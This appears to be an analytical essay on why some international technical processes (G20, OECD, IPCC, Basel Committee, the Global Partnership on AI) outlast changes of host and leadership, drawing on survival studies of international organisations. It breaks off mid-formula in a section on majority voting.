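# Why some international technical processes survive changes of host and political leadership

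## Three ways to organise international technical work

Governments often have to work together on technical matters such as climate, nuclear materials, bank stability and network security. They do so through repeated meetings, permanent offices and joint reviews of the science, and some of these arrangements last far longer than others. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which still reviews climate research for governments. About 330 people, including representatives of 106 member countries, attended its session in Bangkok in March 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). In 2011 the British government opened a series of international conferences on cyberspace in London. The series continued in Budapest, Seoul and The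 Hague, and ended with a fifth conference in New Delhi in November 2017. *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017*, a notice from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), gives the conference dates.

The division of labour may explain the difference better than attendance does: who was responsible for calling the next meeting, and who was still on the payroll after the delegates had gone home. More countries sent people to the last cyberspace conference than to the climate panel's session in Bangkok. *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (Kamel, 2017) reports that the conference's Indian hosts counted close to 4,000 delegates from 124 nations. The panel has also struggled, with its members failing at session after session since January 2024 to agree on a timetable for their next major report.

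### Who does what

Most international technical work takes one of three forms. A summit series is a run of high-level meetings, each organised by a different government. A standing secretariat is a permanent office whose staff serve the whole membership and stay when the host or chair changes. An assessment body reviews existing research for governments and reports what is known.

The same few roles appear in all three arrangements, but different people or institutions fill them. The host is the government that receives the delegates. The chair presides, and may be a government or an elected person. A secretariat sends out papers, arranges rooms and keeps track of what the members agreed. Summits also depend on sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of state or government, who negotiate most of the text before the leaders arrive.

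In the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union, the same government hosts and chairs. The group has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat, as the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025) sets out. Each year another country takes over the presidency and, by the G20's own account, sets the agenda in consultation with the other members. The sherpas oversee the negotiations. The presidency also sets up a temporary secretariat for its term, according to the GPFI, a partnership on access to financial services that the G20 launched.

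The G20 relies on experts who work for other bodies. Officials from national ministries staff its 21 working groups, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and other international organisations supply much of the analysis. Its record-keeping is weaker. The 2025 review, seventeen years after the leaders first met, recommended a central online repository for the group's declarations and final documents. The host pays most of the cost of a summit, which is why *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on how to organise summits, lists shared costs among the advantages of having two hosts.

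The OECD, which works on economic and social policy from Paris, has by contrast a secretariat of more than 3,500 people, including economists, lawyers and statisticians, according to its *Organisational structure*. Member governments still set its strategic direction through their representatives on the Council, and ministers meet once a year, chaired by one or more members, to set priorities for the year ahead. The Council appoints the Secretary-General for five years. The OECD explains in its financial statements that all members pay into the core budget on a fixed scale, with one part split equally and the other based on the size of each economy.

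A treaty can fix these arrangements more firmly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must hold a General Conference every year, at its headquarters unless the members decide otherwise, so nobody has to volunteer to host it. Under the IAEA Statute, the conference elects a new president at the start of each session, who serves until the session ends. The Director General serves four years and heads a staff who may not "seek or receive instructions" from anyone outside the agency.

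An assessment body such as the IPCC divides the work among more parties. WMO and UNEP assign the panel's tasks through resolutions. The Chair sends invitations, member governments make the major decisions together, and the secretariat circulates the main documents, normally at least four weeks before a session, under the IPCC's rules (2013). The host country has little power. In Bangkok, a senior Thai official gave an opening speech, but Jim Skea of the United Kingdom, elected Chair by the members in 2023, ran the meeting, and the panel's permanent secretariat came from Geneva to support it.

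Hundreds of volunteers write the IPCC's reports, and the panel pays them no salary. Its funding comes from several sources. Under the financial procedures of the IPCC (2011), WMO pays for the post of Secretary and the secretariat's offices, and UNEP pays for the Deputy Secretary. A trust fund, with contributions from the sponsoring agencies and governments, covers much of the rest. Some governments also give support in kind, for instance to the small technical units that assist the authors. Unlike the OECD, the panel had no agreed scale of payments. Its members were considering one in 2011, with a ceiling of 25 per cent on any single contribution, but they put off the decision.

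| Task | Summit series (G20) | Standing secretariat (OECD, IAEA) | Assessment body (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the meeting | This year's host | Standing rules require a yearly meeting | The elected Chair |
| Writes the agenda | The host, after consulting members | Members, through a council or conference | Parent agencies set the task; members adopt each agenda |
| Keeps the records | The host's temporary office | The secretariat | The secretariat |
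| Employs the experts | Ministries and outside organisations | The secretariat | Nobody; authors volunteer |
| Pays | Mainly the host | All members | Parent agencies, a trust fund, support in kind |

In a summit series, the host government is responsible for most of the tasks and hands them all over at once. This gives it a strong reason to make its own meeting succeed, but a weaker one to prepare for the next. G20 members have tried to ease the handover with a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts coordinate their work.

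A permanent office solves the handover problem, but it needs steady funding, and members have to negotiate over where it is based and whom it answers to. Velasco and colleagues add that the organisation housing a secretariat can deter governments. Their example is China, which is not a member of the OECD and might not trust a secretariat that the OECD ran.

### Mixed forms, and bodies without a treaty

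Few real processes fit a single column of the table. The climate panel is an assessment body with a standing secretariat. The International Transport Forum, which has 69 member countries, shares the OECD's administration but is politically independent. It both researches transport policy and holds an annual summit of transport ministers. The yearly UN climate conferences move from country to country like a summit series, but the climate convention's secretariat organises them. Even the G20, which has no staff of its own, relies on the OECD and the IMF for much of its continuity.

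Organisations in all three forms can also be classed as formal or informal. Formal organisations are based on a treaty that governments sign and ratify and that binds them in law. Informal ones are based on a weaker agreement, such as a joint declaration or a memorandum of understanding. By that definition, informal bodies make up one-third of the international organisations now operating, according to *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, a study of their membership. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal organisation more narrowly, as a high-level association of three or more states that meets repeatedly on the basis of openly stated expectations and has neither a treaty nor a secretariat. The G20 is informal by both definitions. The IPCC falls in between, because it has a secretariat but no treaty of its own.

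Governments have reasons to prefer informal organisations, which let them start quickly, speak frankly, change the subject when circumstances change, and leave without breaking the law. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32 per cent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, against 4 per cent of formal ones, which they attribute to governments' wish to keep their freedom of action and their secrets where the stakes are highest. In the survey behind the 2025 review, 80 per cent of G20 members agreed that the group's level of informality was appropriate, although a majority also named weak continuity from year to year as one reason the group had become less effective.

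Informal organisations appear to die out less often than formal ones, even though governments can leave them so easily. Of the 149 informal organisations that Vabulas and Snidal identified since 1815, only 19, or 13 per cent, had ended without a replacement. They cite a separate count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in which 34 per cent of formal organisations had died. The G7 grew out of a single meeting at Rambouillet in France in 1975 that nobody had intended to repeat.

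The comparison is less reliable than it looks, though. Vabulas and Snidal point out that informal organisations are younger on average and have had less time to fail. They also concede that established groups leave more evidence, and a researcher could easily miss a group that met twice and then stopped. A further 36 of the 149 acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both, so about a quarter of the sample lasted by becoming more formal. The figures do show that a process without a treaty isn't bound to collapse, but they don't show whether a secretariat helps.

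### Two kinds of shock

A process that depends on governments has to cope with changes in them, including changes of host. These happen on a schedule, so everybody can prepare for them. The G20 presidency rotates every year among five regional groups of countries, under principles that the leaders agreed at Cannes in 2011. Each new host brings its own officials and priorities, and successive presidencies have added so many working groups that 80 per cent of members are now dissatisfied with the number on the sherpas' side. Schedules can also fail. The IDSA's *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* recounts that India held the 2017 cyberspace conference only because Mexico, the original host, had said it could not.

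The other shock is a change of government in an important member. Election dates are usually known in advance, but not who will win or how the winner will view a predecessor's commitments. In February 2025, two weeks after taking office, President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation to which the United States belonged. On 7 January 2026, he ordered withdrawal from 66 of them. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, includes the IPCC in the list. The panel still met in Bangkok eleven weeks later. Its trust fund was shrinking by then, but UNEP's director told the delegates that spending had exceeded contributions for the past few years, so the American order cannot be the whole cause.

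This kind of shock also affects informal groups, though it often leaves less of a written record. Germany, France and Poland have consulted one another since 1991 in the Weimar Triangle. After the Polish election of 2015 brought a national-conservative party to power, relations within the group cooled, although nobody abolished it. In 2018 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, was trying to revive it.

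A change of host can also coincide with a change of political leadership. The G20 presidency for 2026 passed by rotation to the United States, whose administration was already reviewing the country's membership of international bodies.

Technical work copes badly with changes of host or political leadership because it moves more slowly than politics. The IPCC completed its six major assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gaps between them, of five to nine years, were all longer than an American presidential term. For the seventh, the members elected new leaders in July 2023, but the three working groups did not hold their first joint lead author meeting until December 2025. A G20 host holds the presidency for one year. How long leaders stay interested in a technical subject is harder to measure, but a sherpa preparing a summit has months to produce something that a leader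 can announce. The specialists needed for the work may take years to train and to learn to trust one another, so a government that loses interest halfway through can undo more than it intended.

### The AI bodies

Governments have been building technical processes for artificial intelligence since 2023, and these also take different forms. The AI summits are a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The institute network, founded in 2024, links government institutes that test advanced AI systems and study their safety. It had members from nine countries and the European Union when Velasco and colleagues described it in January 2025, and it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. An assessment body produces the international scientific reports on AI,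 which review research on what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they carry. The first of these, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, came out of the Bletchley summit.

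## What it means for a process to survive

The cyberspace conferences have stopped and the climate panel still meets, but most cases are less clear. An organisation can keep its name and office while doing almost nothing, or disappear from the records while its staff carry on the same work for a different employer. Whether a secretariat or a troika helps a process to survive therefore depends partly on what counts as survival.

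### Death, replacement and integration

Political scientists who count international organisations usually define an organisation as alive if it has at least three member states, holds a plenary session (a meeting of the whole membership) at least once every ten years, and has a secretariat with an address. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) used this definition in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* to trace what became of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. When an organisation no longer meets all three conditions, they record a failure, a term from survival statistics, and classify it as one of three types.

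Replacement means that the work passes to a newly founded body with a similar mandate, membership or headquarters. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which coordinated American aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan, became the OECD in 1961. It kept the same Paris headquarters and largely the same members, and added the United States. Integration means that the work passes to an existing body. The Schengen Agreement, under which European countries gave up checks at their shared borders, began outside the European Communities and became part of the European Union in 1999. An organisation counts as dead only if it ends without replacement or integration.

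By 2014, 89 of the 150 organisations still existed, 36 had ended without a successor, 16 had been replaced and 9 had moved into an existing body. So 25 of the 61 that ended, or about two in five, passed their work on. Debre and Dijkstra defend calling these cases failures on the grounds that the original treaties no longer allowed the members to move forward, but the word doesn't fit some of them well. When the EU absorbed the Schengen arrangements in 1999, for example, a traveller crossing from France to Germany would not have noticed a change.

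The definition also fits many technical processes badly. It requires a permanent secretariat, which the G20 lacks, so the G20 has never counted as alive, although its leaders have been meeting since 2008. The definition also allows ten years between meetings, which is a long gap. The last of the cyberspace conferences was held in New Delhi in November 2017, and if they had had a permanent office, they would count as alive until November 2027.

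### Organisations that meet but achieve little

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray looked at what organisations did as well as whether they existed. The study covered 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All of them aimed at free trade among their members or something more ambitious, so Gray could judge them by the same measure. Gray used a gravity model, a standard tool in economics, to predict how much countries would trade from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they shared a border, a language or a colonial past. Gray then subtracted the predicted trade from the actual trade for each organisation in each year.

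An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. It counted as a "zombie" if it stayed active without making progress on its main task, meaning that its members traded less than predicted. It counted as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard directory, had dropped it or marked it inactive. About 52 per cent of the sample were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

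Organisations can also become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency. Its members next met in full in 2012. Under a strict reading of the ten-year rule, it would have counted as dead from 2004, but Gray classed it as a zombie from 1994 and as alive again in 2013.

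Trade is an indirect measure of an organisation's work. A secretariat cannot make firms export, and most countries belong to several trade agreements at once, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Gray therefore treats the prediction as a minimum standard. Most technical processes have no such standard, because nobody can calculate, for example, how many network intrusions to expect in a group of countries. The 38 per cent is good evidence that existence is a weak test, but the figure may not hold for bodies that deal with cybersecurity or climate.

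Gray has since moved from three categories to four. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death, and compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past record instead of an outside benchmark. One example is the OEEC, which an observer in 1958 could reasonably have called a zombie. By the late 1950s the Marshall Plan money had run down and talks on a European free trade area had failed, but the members kept meeting, which gave them a place to negotiate what became the OECD.

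### Four tests

A process that continues to exist may still lose its agenda, its experts or its legitimacy, meaning its acceptance by the governments and specialists it addresses. Existence and these three features each have a sign that outsiders can observe, but any of the signs can mislead.

| Test | Observable sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Meetings and outputs, compared with the body's own past | A quiet period may come before a reform |
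| Agenda | Share of earlier items that the next meeting takes up again | Old items may survive at the bottom of a much longer list |
| Experts | Share of earlier experts who return | Some bodies replace their experts on purpose |
| Legitimacy | Governments that still attend, pay, join and endorse texts | Governments may stay because leaving would attract attention |

The agenda and expert tests are simple fractions:

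carry-over rate = items on both agendas ÷ items on the earlier agenda

return rate = experts in both rounds ÷ experts in the earlier round

If a summit's agenda has ten items and the next host keeps four of them, the carry-over rate is 40 per cent. If the next host keeps all ten and adds twenty more, the rate is 100 per cent, even though the original items make up only a third of the new agenda. It helps to calculate that share as well, particularly for groups such as the G20 whose agendas have grown from year to year.

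A low carry-over rate does not prove agenda drift, a change of subject that the members never decided on together, because the members may have deliberately adopted a new mandate. To tell the two apart, one has to find out whether the members made the decision or the next host sent out a different programme.

Legitimacy is the hardest of the four to measure, and no single figure captures it. Paying dues is stronger evidence that a government considers the process legitimate than sending a minister to a summit, because dues cost money and a government may send a minister only for publicity.

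### New subjects and new names

The World Bank has kept its name, but its work has changed. Governments founded it to finance reconstruction after the Second World War, but the Marshall Plan soon took over that task. In the 1950s, as Gray describes, the Bank lent mainly for infrastructure and energy projects. George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, turned it towards the problems of poorer and newly independent countries and made economic research central to its lending. The Bank easily passes the existence test, but its carry-over rate from the 1940s would be low.

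An organisation that is failing at its first task can also survive by taking up a new one. The Economic Community of West African States was founded in 1975 to integrate its members' economies, but it did little to free trade. It turned to security in 1990, when it intervened in the Liberian civil war, and later built peacekeeping arrangements that many regard as the most effective in Africa. Gray acknowledges that trade scores do not capture this kind of success.

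Names are an even poorer guide. Central American governments have run their integration scheme under three names since 1951, with few changes to its members or mandate, and Gray reads such renaming as an attempt to revive a stagnant body. But bodies that are working well also change their names. The OECD's committee on computer and communications policy has had three further names, the latest since 2024, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Under one of those names, in 2018, the committee formed an expert group to prepare the OECD's principles on AI, and the group worked well enough for the committee to agree on a lasting network of AI experts the following year. The network of AI safety institutes, renamed in December 2025, should likewise be judged by its work rather than its name.

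### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) has kept its name while nearly everything else about it has changed. It began in 2020 with four themes and fifteen founding members, which are listed in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. According to a Canadian government statement quoted by Stephen Downes, a centre in Montreal supported the work on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre in Paris supported the work on the future of jobs and on innovation and commercialisation. The OECD housed the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France.

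That agreement was due to end in December 2023. According to GPAI's concept note on the merger (GPAI, 2024), the members failed to negotiate a new one, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024. A working group then gave them the choice of keeping GPAI's structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint partnership in March and approved the final text on 26 June.

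GPAI's members had not planned their partnership with the OECD for long. In December 2023, their ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, in New Delhi, the members recalled that promise in the same declaration that announced the partnership (GPAI, 2024).

In Debre and Dijkstra's terms, this was integration, although GPAI kept its brand. Its ministers still meet, its plenary is meant to meet twice a year, and a casual visitor to its website might not notice that control of the organisation had changed. However, in an article on India's AI summit of February 2026, the OECD called it "its Global Partnership on AI".

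GPAI kept its members through the merger. The merged partnership began with 44 countries (OECD, 2024) and now has 46 and the European Union, including all fifteen founding members. Eight of the 46 countries are outside the OECD, and the concept note gives them equal standing in the partnership's decisions. The note also proposed cutting the annual fee for members like these, which do not contribute to the OECD's core budget, from 54,000 euros to 20,000. In return, GPAI now works under OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's.

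It is harder to tell how many of GPAI's experts stayed. The merger combined its expert group with the OECD's own network, which had more than 250 people by the OECD's count. The combined community has more than 500. That total could mean that almost all of GPAI's original experts stayed, or that many left and new nominees replaced them.

The expert centres in Montreal and Paris still operate, along with a third in Tokyo, and all three reported to GPAI's ministers in February 2026. Their governments fund them directly, which protected them when the hosting agreement lapsed. Each has a seat on the steering group that prepares GPAI's decisions, but they attend the plenary, where members make those decisions, as observers without a vote. The centres may also run projects outside the official work programme, but these carry a separate, affiliated brand and receive no money from GPAI's budget.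 The Tokyo centre's May 2025 workshop, which brought together more than 170 people, ran as a "GPAI-associated project", according to the OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop*.

The old agenda has largely gone. In the statement on the February 2026 meeting, GPAI (2026) listed six key projects:

- tracking AI policy, computing capacity and investment
- a reporting framework for companies' voluntary commitments under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative
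- analysis of new developments such as AI agents
- a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments
- the effects of AI on agriculture and other sectors

None of GPAI's four original themes appears by name, so by a strict count none carried over. A more generous reader might match the catalogue with responsible AI and the agriculture work with innovation, making two out of four. Two of the projects extend tools that carry the OECD's name, and computing capacity was already a priority of the OECD's own programme. Work on jobs continues mainly at the centres. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes both a network of laboratories that study AI in the workplace and a student project that GPAI's former group on the future of work launched in 2021.

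This change was probably deliberate, because the plenary, where every member sits, has to endorse the work programme. But once the members had accepted the OECD's staff and budget, they were likely to end up with much of its agenda.

The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined, and governments rarely apply to pay dues to a body they don't value. But the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no ministerial declaration after December 2024. The February 2026 meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, which commits the other members to less than a text they had adopted themselves would.

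### What dissolved organisations leave behind

Partial survival like GPAI's is common. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) studied 26 major international organisations that had ended. They gave each one up to three points for legal and institutional continuity: one if another body took over its functions, one if that body copied its structure, and one if legal documents linked the two. They gave up to three more for assets: one for the transfer of property, one for the transfer of a substantial part of the staff, and one if the transfer was full and automatic. Nine of the 26 transferred completely to a successor, twelve transferred in part, and five did not transfer at all.

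Formal records leave out much of this. The two main datasets record different outcomes for roughly a fifth of the organisations that ended. One lists the League of Nations as replaced, the other as dead. The UN Charter does not mention the League, yet the United Nations took over its Geneva headquarters and about 200 of its officials.

Functions seem to move more easily than people. When the European Union absorbed the tasks of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, it took on two of that organisation's agencies but only three officials from its secretariat. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) inherited the library and archives of the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, but the institute's staff had to be let go. When the FAO itself moved from Washington to Rome in 1951, two-thirds of its employees refused to go. Such moves set back technical work because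 a new institution can copy a mandate quickly but may need years to rebuild a group of specialists.

The figure of 21 out of 26 probably overstates how often smaller processes live on. Dijkstra and colleagues chose organisations with a large membership, strong institutions or at least 50 staff because they expected continuity to be most likely there. A summit series has no building to hand over and few employees of its own. When it stops, its work can continue only in national ministries or in the organisations that supplied its experts.

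### When a process should end

Survival is not always worth having. The International Institute of Agriculture stayed open through the 1930s with its host government's support, but under Mussolini it became an instrument of fascist diplomacy with links to Nazi Germany. An organisation can also outlive its purpose because its employees want to keep their jobs. Debre and Dijkstra cite the political economist Susan Strange, who argued that international officials will fight for their generous pensions. Gray points out that an organisation's level of activity does not show how well it performs, and that winding down can be right for one that has done its job.

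Some organisations leave no gap when they end. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, is one of the five organisations in the afterlives study that nobody replaced, and its members had little reason to want a successor. Other endings save money. GPAI's members cited the cost of two overlapping secretariats as a reason for the merger, and the lower fee suggests they were right.

Still, a dormant organisation may be worth keeping. Gray notes that it can preserve legal authority, working contacts and institutional memory at low cost, and that governments can revive it when conditions change. If they close it, they save that cost but may have to negotiate a new mandate during a crisis.

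Governments can also misjudge when a task is finished. They set up the International Refugee Organization in 1946 as a temporary agency for people displaced by the Second World War. It employed nearly 2,900 international officials in 1949 and gave refuge and resettlement support to 1.5 million people. It closed in 1952, when many refugees still had nowhere to go. The new UN High Commissioner for Refugees became responsible for them. That office had a staff of 99 in 1953 and was not supposed to run camps or charter ships.

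## Standing secretariats and the evidence that they prolong life

When a chair steps down or a government falls, somebody has to know what the members agreed last time and who promised to do what. In a summit series, the host's officials hold most of that knowledge, and they then move on to other work. A standing secretariat keeps it in one office and employs people whose jobs depend on the meetings continuing. Organisations with large secretariats die far less often than those with small ones. It is harder to establish whether the staff are the reason, because governments may hire more people for the organisations they already want to keep.

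### What the staff do

Much of a secretariat's work is clerical. Suppose a committee adopts a standard one year and gets a new chair the next. The secretariat can give the new chair the text, a record of who objected to which paragraph, and a list of the working groups that have yet to report. Before the next meeting, its officials can ask each delegation what wording it could accept and circulate a draft. Afterwards, they can follow up with members that have not kept their promises. None of this requires power over governments. A host government could do the same work, but only until its year as host ended.

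The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, has relied on this kind of work for half a century. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, founded it in December 1974, according to UIA's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS)*. Under its *Charter*, the Committee makes decisions by consensus, and they have no legal force. Its *Organisation and governance* lists ten chairs between 1974 and 2024, from institutions in five countries. The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

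The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks in Basel, provides the small secretariat of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The staff keep the Committee's records, make sure information reaches every member in time, and coordinate the working groups. If the chair leaves early, the Secretary General takes over the chair's functions until the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee appoint a successor. Members have also agreed to adopt the standards at home by set dates and to undergo reviews of whether they have done so. Those reviews would be difficult without reliable records on each member.

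Secretariat staff can have longer experience of the Committee than any chair. Neil Esho joined the secretariat in 2006 and became Secretary General in February 2022, according to Singapore FinTech Festival's *Neil Esho*. In between, three chairs held office and the Committee finished Basel III, a package of banking reforms on which Esho worked. But most of the professional staff are on temporary loan from the member institutions and have careers to go back to, so they have less reason than permanent officials to keep the Committee going for the sake of their jobs. The Committee has therefore probably lasted more because of the secretariat's clerical work than because staff were protecting their jobs.

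A committee that uses another organisation's office is exposed to that organisation's decisions. The BIS has suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings, although the Committee still lists the bank as a member.

Larger secretariats can do more than keep a process in order. Debre and Dijkstra collect examples from other scholars' case studies. Officials of the European Union's Council secretariat helped governments conclude a series of treaty negotiations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought the IMF had outlived its usefulness, but its staff were central to giving it a new role that included lending to wealthy economies. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency kept working by lobbying other governments to pledge more.

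Officials also have a personal interest in their organization's survival. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman wrote that American government agencies "are not helpless, passive pawns" in the politics that affect their lives. According to the sociologist Nitsan Chorev, World Health Organization officials coped with outside pressure partly by playing member states off against one another. Compromise, fundraising and self-defence are hard to separate in practice, because an official who finds a compromise that keeps two governments participating also protects their own job.

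### UNESCO after 2011

On 31 October 2011, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine as a full member. US laws from the 1990s then required the United States to stop paying its dues, which made up 22 per cent of the agency's budget. The case is unusually informative because the cut was unrelated to how well UNESCO was working. Governments usually cut an organisation's funding because they already think little of it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the cut from the effect of the low opinion.

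UNESCO faced an immediate shortfall. ACA, a European association for academic cooperation, put it at $65 million by the end of 2011, while DW's *Own goal for the USA?* gives $72 million for the unpaid American contribution. The 2012–2013 budget was $653 million, so losing 22 per cent of it added a further shortfall of about $144 million. UNESCO's Director-General, Irina Bokova, announced emergency measures in November and opened a fund for donations, to which Saudi Arabia and Norway gave $20 million each. Together, these donations would have covered more than half of the first shortfall but less than a fifth of the combined total. The new funders gave UNESCO time, but it had to cover most of the remaining shortfall by cutting spending.

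The United States remained a member of UNESCO and even won a seat on its Executive Board, an anomaly to which Hüfner (2012) objected in *UNESCO is in danger*. The official budget was still based on receiving the American money. *UNESCO*, a book chapter on the organisation's budgeting, describes procedures that remained highly routine throughout the crisis and credits the staff with keeping the work going. It also finds that the staff had limited influence on the substance of the budget, in an organisation whose members and departments were both divided by policy field.

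Debre and Dijkstra cite UNESCO as a case in which the staff led the response to a crisis, but the 2019 article they cite, by Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt, found that attempts at reform between 2011 and 2013 failed or had limited results. The secretariat and the member states both made major efforts, but the article concludes that reform fell short because they never acted together at the right time.

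UNESCO therefore survived, but its standing appears to have suffered. Devex's *Has UNESCO lost its way?* reports that Nick Burnett, who ran the agency's education work until 2009, later wrote that it was no longer the respected voice on education it had once been. Burnett blamed internal politics as well as the inadequate budget, so the loss of American money may not explain the whole decline.

### How often organisations die

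One surviving case is weak evidence about secretariats in general. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 of the 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. Scholars had long assumed that nearly all international organisations survived. Half of those that ended had lasted less than about two decades, and their average age when they ended was 23 years.

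The 39 per cent includes many organisations whose work continued elsewhere. Successors replaced 61 of them, and another 40 merged with or moved into other bodies. That leaves at most 117, or 21 per cent of all those founded, that ended without passing on their work. Of these, 58 were formally dissolved and 48 fell out of use.

Technical and scientific organisations were more likely to survive than most. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that their risk of ending was about 40 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar economic organisations, and about 53 per cent lower if mergers and successions do not count as deaths. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the First World War or in the decade after it, including only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The survivors included the bodies that set rules for international post and telecommunications, which governments needed regardless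 of who won the war.

Having their own resources may also have helped secretariats survive. The commission that managed shipping on the lower Danube collected fees from ships, borrowed money on private markets and ran its own vessels. It survived the First World War even though the victors expelled four of its members, including Germany and Russia. A secretariat for standardising the names of drugs, founded in 1902, had only nine member states when the war began. Travel became difficult, funds fell, and its work soon stopped.

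Organisations with more members also lasted longer. One of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's explanations is that more members bring a larger budget and staff, but the dataset has no staff figures to check this.

### Fifty staff and the risk of death

Debre and Dijkstra gathered figures on staff for a sample of 150 organisations, drawn from a list of 534 and matched to it by region and subject. They then made sure that the sample included six prominent bodies, among them the UN, the EU and NATO. The sample had enough deaths (36) and replacements (16) to analyse each separately, but too few cases of integration (9).

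The average lifespan of the dead organisations would be a poor guide to these risks, because it leaves out those that still exist. An organisation founded in 2000 and still active in 2014 had lasted at least fourteen years, but its final lifespan was unknown. The Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical research, uses this incomplete information. Each time an organisation dies, the model compares its features with those of all the others that reached the same age. An organisation that is still active when the data end is included in these comparisons up to its last recorded age.

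The quantity of interest is the hazard, which is the risk of dying at a given age for an organisation that has reached it. In symbols:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are features such as the size of the staff or the number of members, and the b's are estimated coefficients. The baseline can rise or fall with age in any way, and each feature multiplies it. If x is 1 for a large staff and 0 for a small one, exp(b) is the hazard ratio, the risk for a large organisation divided by the risk for a small one that is the same age and otherwise alike.

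Debre and Dijkstra classed a secretariat as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff. They argue that a smaller one can arrange meetings, translate and give legal advice, but is unlikely to have policy departments. The threshold also falls near the middle of their sample, which runs from bodies with no staff to the EU with 43,000. Staff size does not simply follow membership. A Latin American organisation for plant and animal health had 8 founding members and 300 staff, while the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on arms exports, had 42 members and 13 staff.

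For the years 1945 to 2014, the coefficient on a large staff is −2.22, with a standard error of 0.862:

hazard ratio = exp(−2.22) ≈ 0.11

95% interval = exp(−2.22 ± 1.96 × 0.862) ≈ 0.02 to 0.59

The best estimate is that a large staff is associated with an 89 per cent lower risk of death in any year, but the data are compatible with anything from 41 to 98 per cent. If a small organisation has a 2 per cent risk of dying each year, its chance of dying within fifty years is about 64 per cent. For a large one, the chance would be about 10 per cent at the best estimate, with a range of 2 to 45 per cent. Even the difference between 64 and 45 per cent would matter to a government designing a new body.

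The model for the whole period from 1815 gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of −1.46 and a hazard ratio of about 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.80). The two models measure disagreement among members differently because there are no UN voting records for the years before the UN. The longer period also includes the death of the Rhineland Commission, an Allied body that oversaw occupied German territory after the First World War and one of only four large organisations in the sample to die.

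A large staff had no clear effect on whether an organisation was replaced, but institutionalisation mattered. This is how elaborate an organisation's structures and powers are, for instance whether it can settle disputes between its members. Organisations with medium or high institutionalisation had about a fifth of the replacement risk of those with low institutionalisation (a hazard ratio of 0.19, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.86). Governments that have spent years negotiating a complicated treaty may not want to start again. Governments were more likely to replace an organisation when their votes at the UN diverged, perhaps because they hoped that a new one would break a deadlock.

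### Flexible treaties and majority votes

Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of treaty flexibility on either the death or the replacement of international organizations, although they had expected it to prolong life. Flexible treaties, which lawyers and diplomats spend much effort drafting, may let members withdraw or amend the text, or may set a mandate vague enough to cover new problems.

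This null result is weak evidence that flexible rules make no difference to survival. The combined measure of flexibility has a hazard ratio for death of about 1.13, but the interval runs from 0.37 to 3.4, so the data are consistent with flexible rules cutting the risk by nearly two-thirds or more than tripling it. Most treaties also follow the same template, and only about a quarter lack an amendment or withdrawal clause, which leaves few organisations for comparison. The study did not cover informal flexibility, such as a chair's freedom to add a subject to the agenda, which may matter more to a committee without a treaty.

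Majority voting did show an effect, but it changed with age. In the model that separates the different kinds of flexibility, the combined coefficient for an organisation that can take decisions by majority is:

6.000 − 2.381 × ln(age in years)

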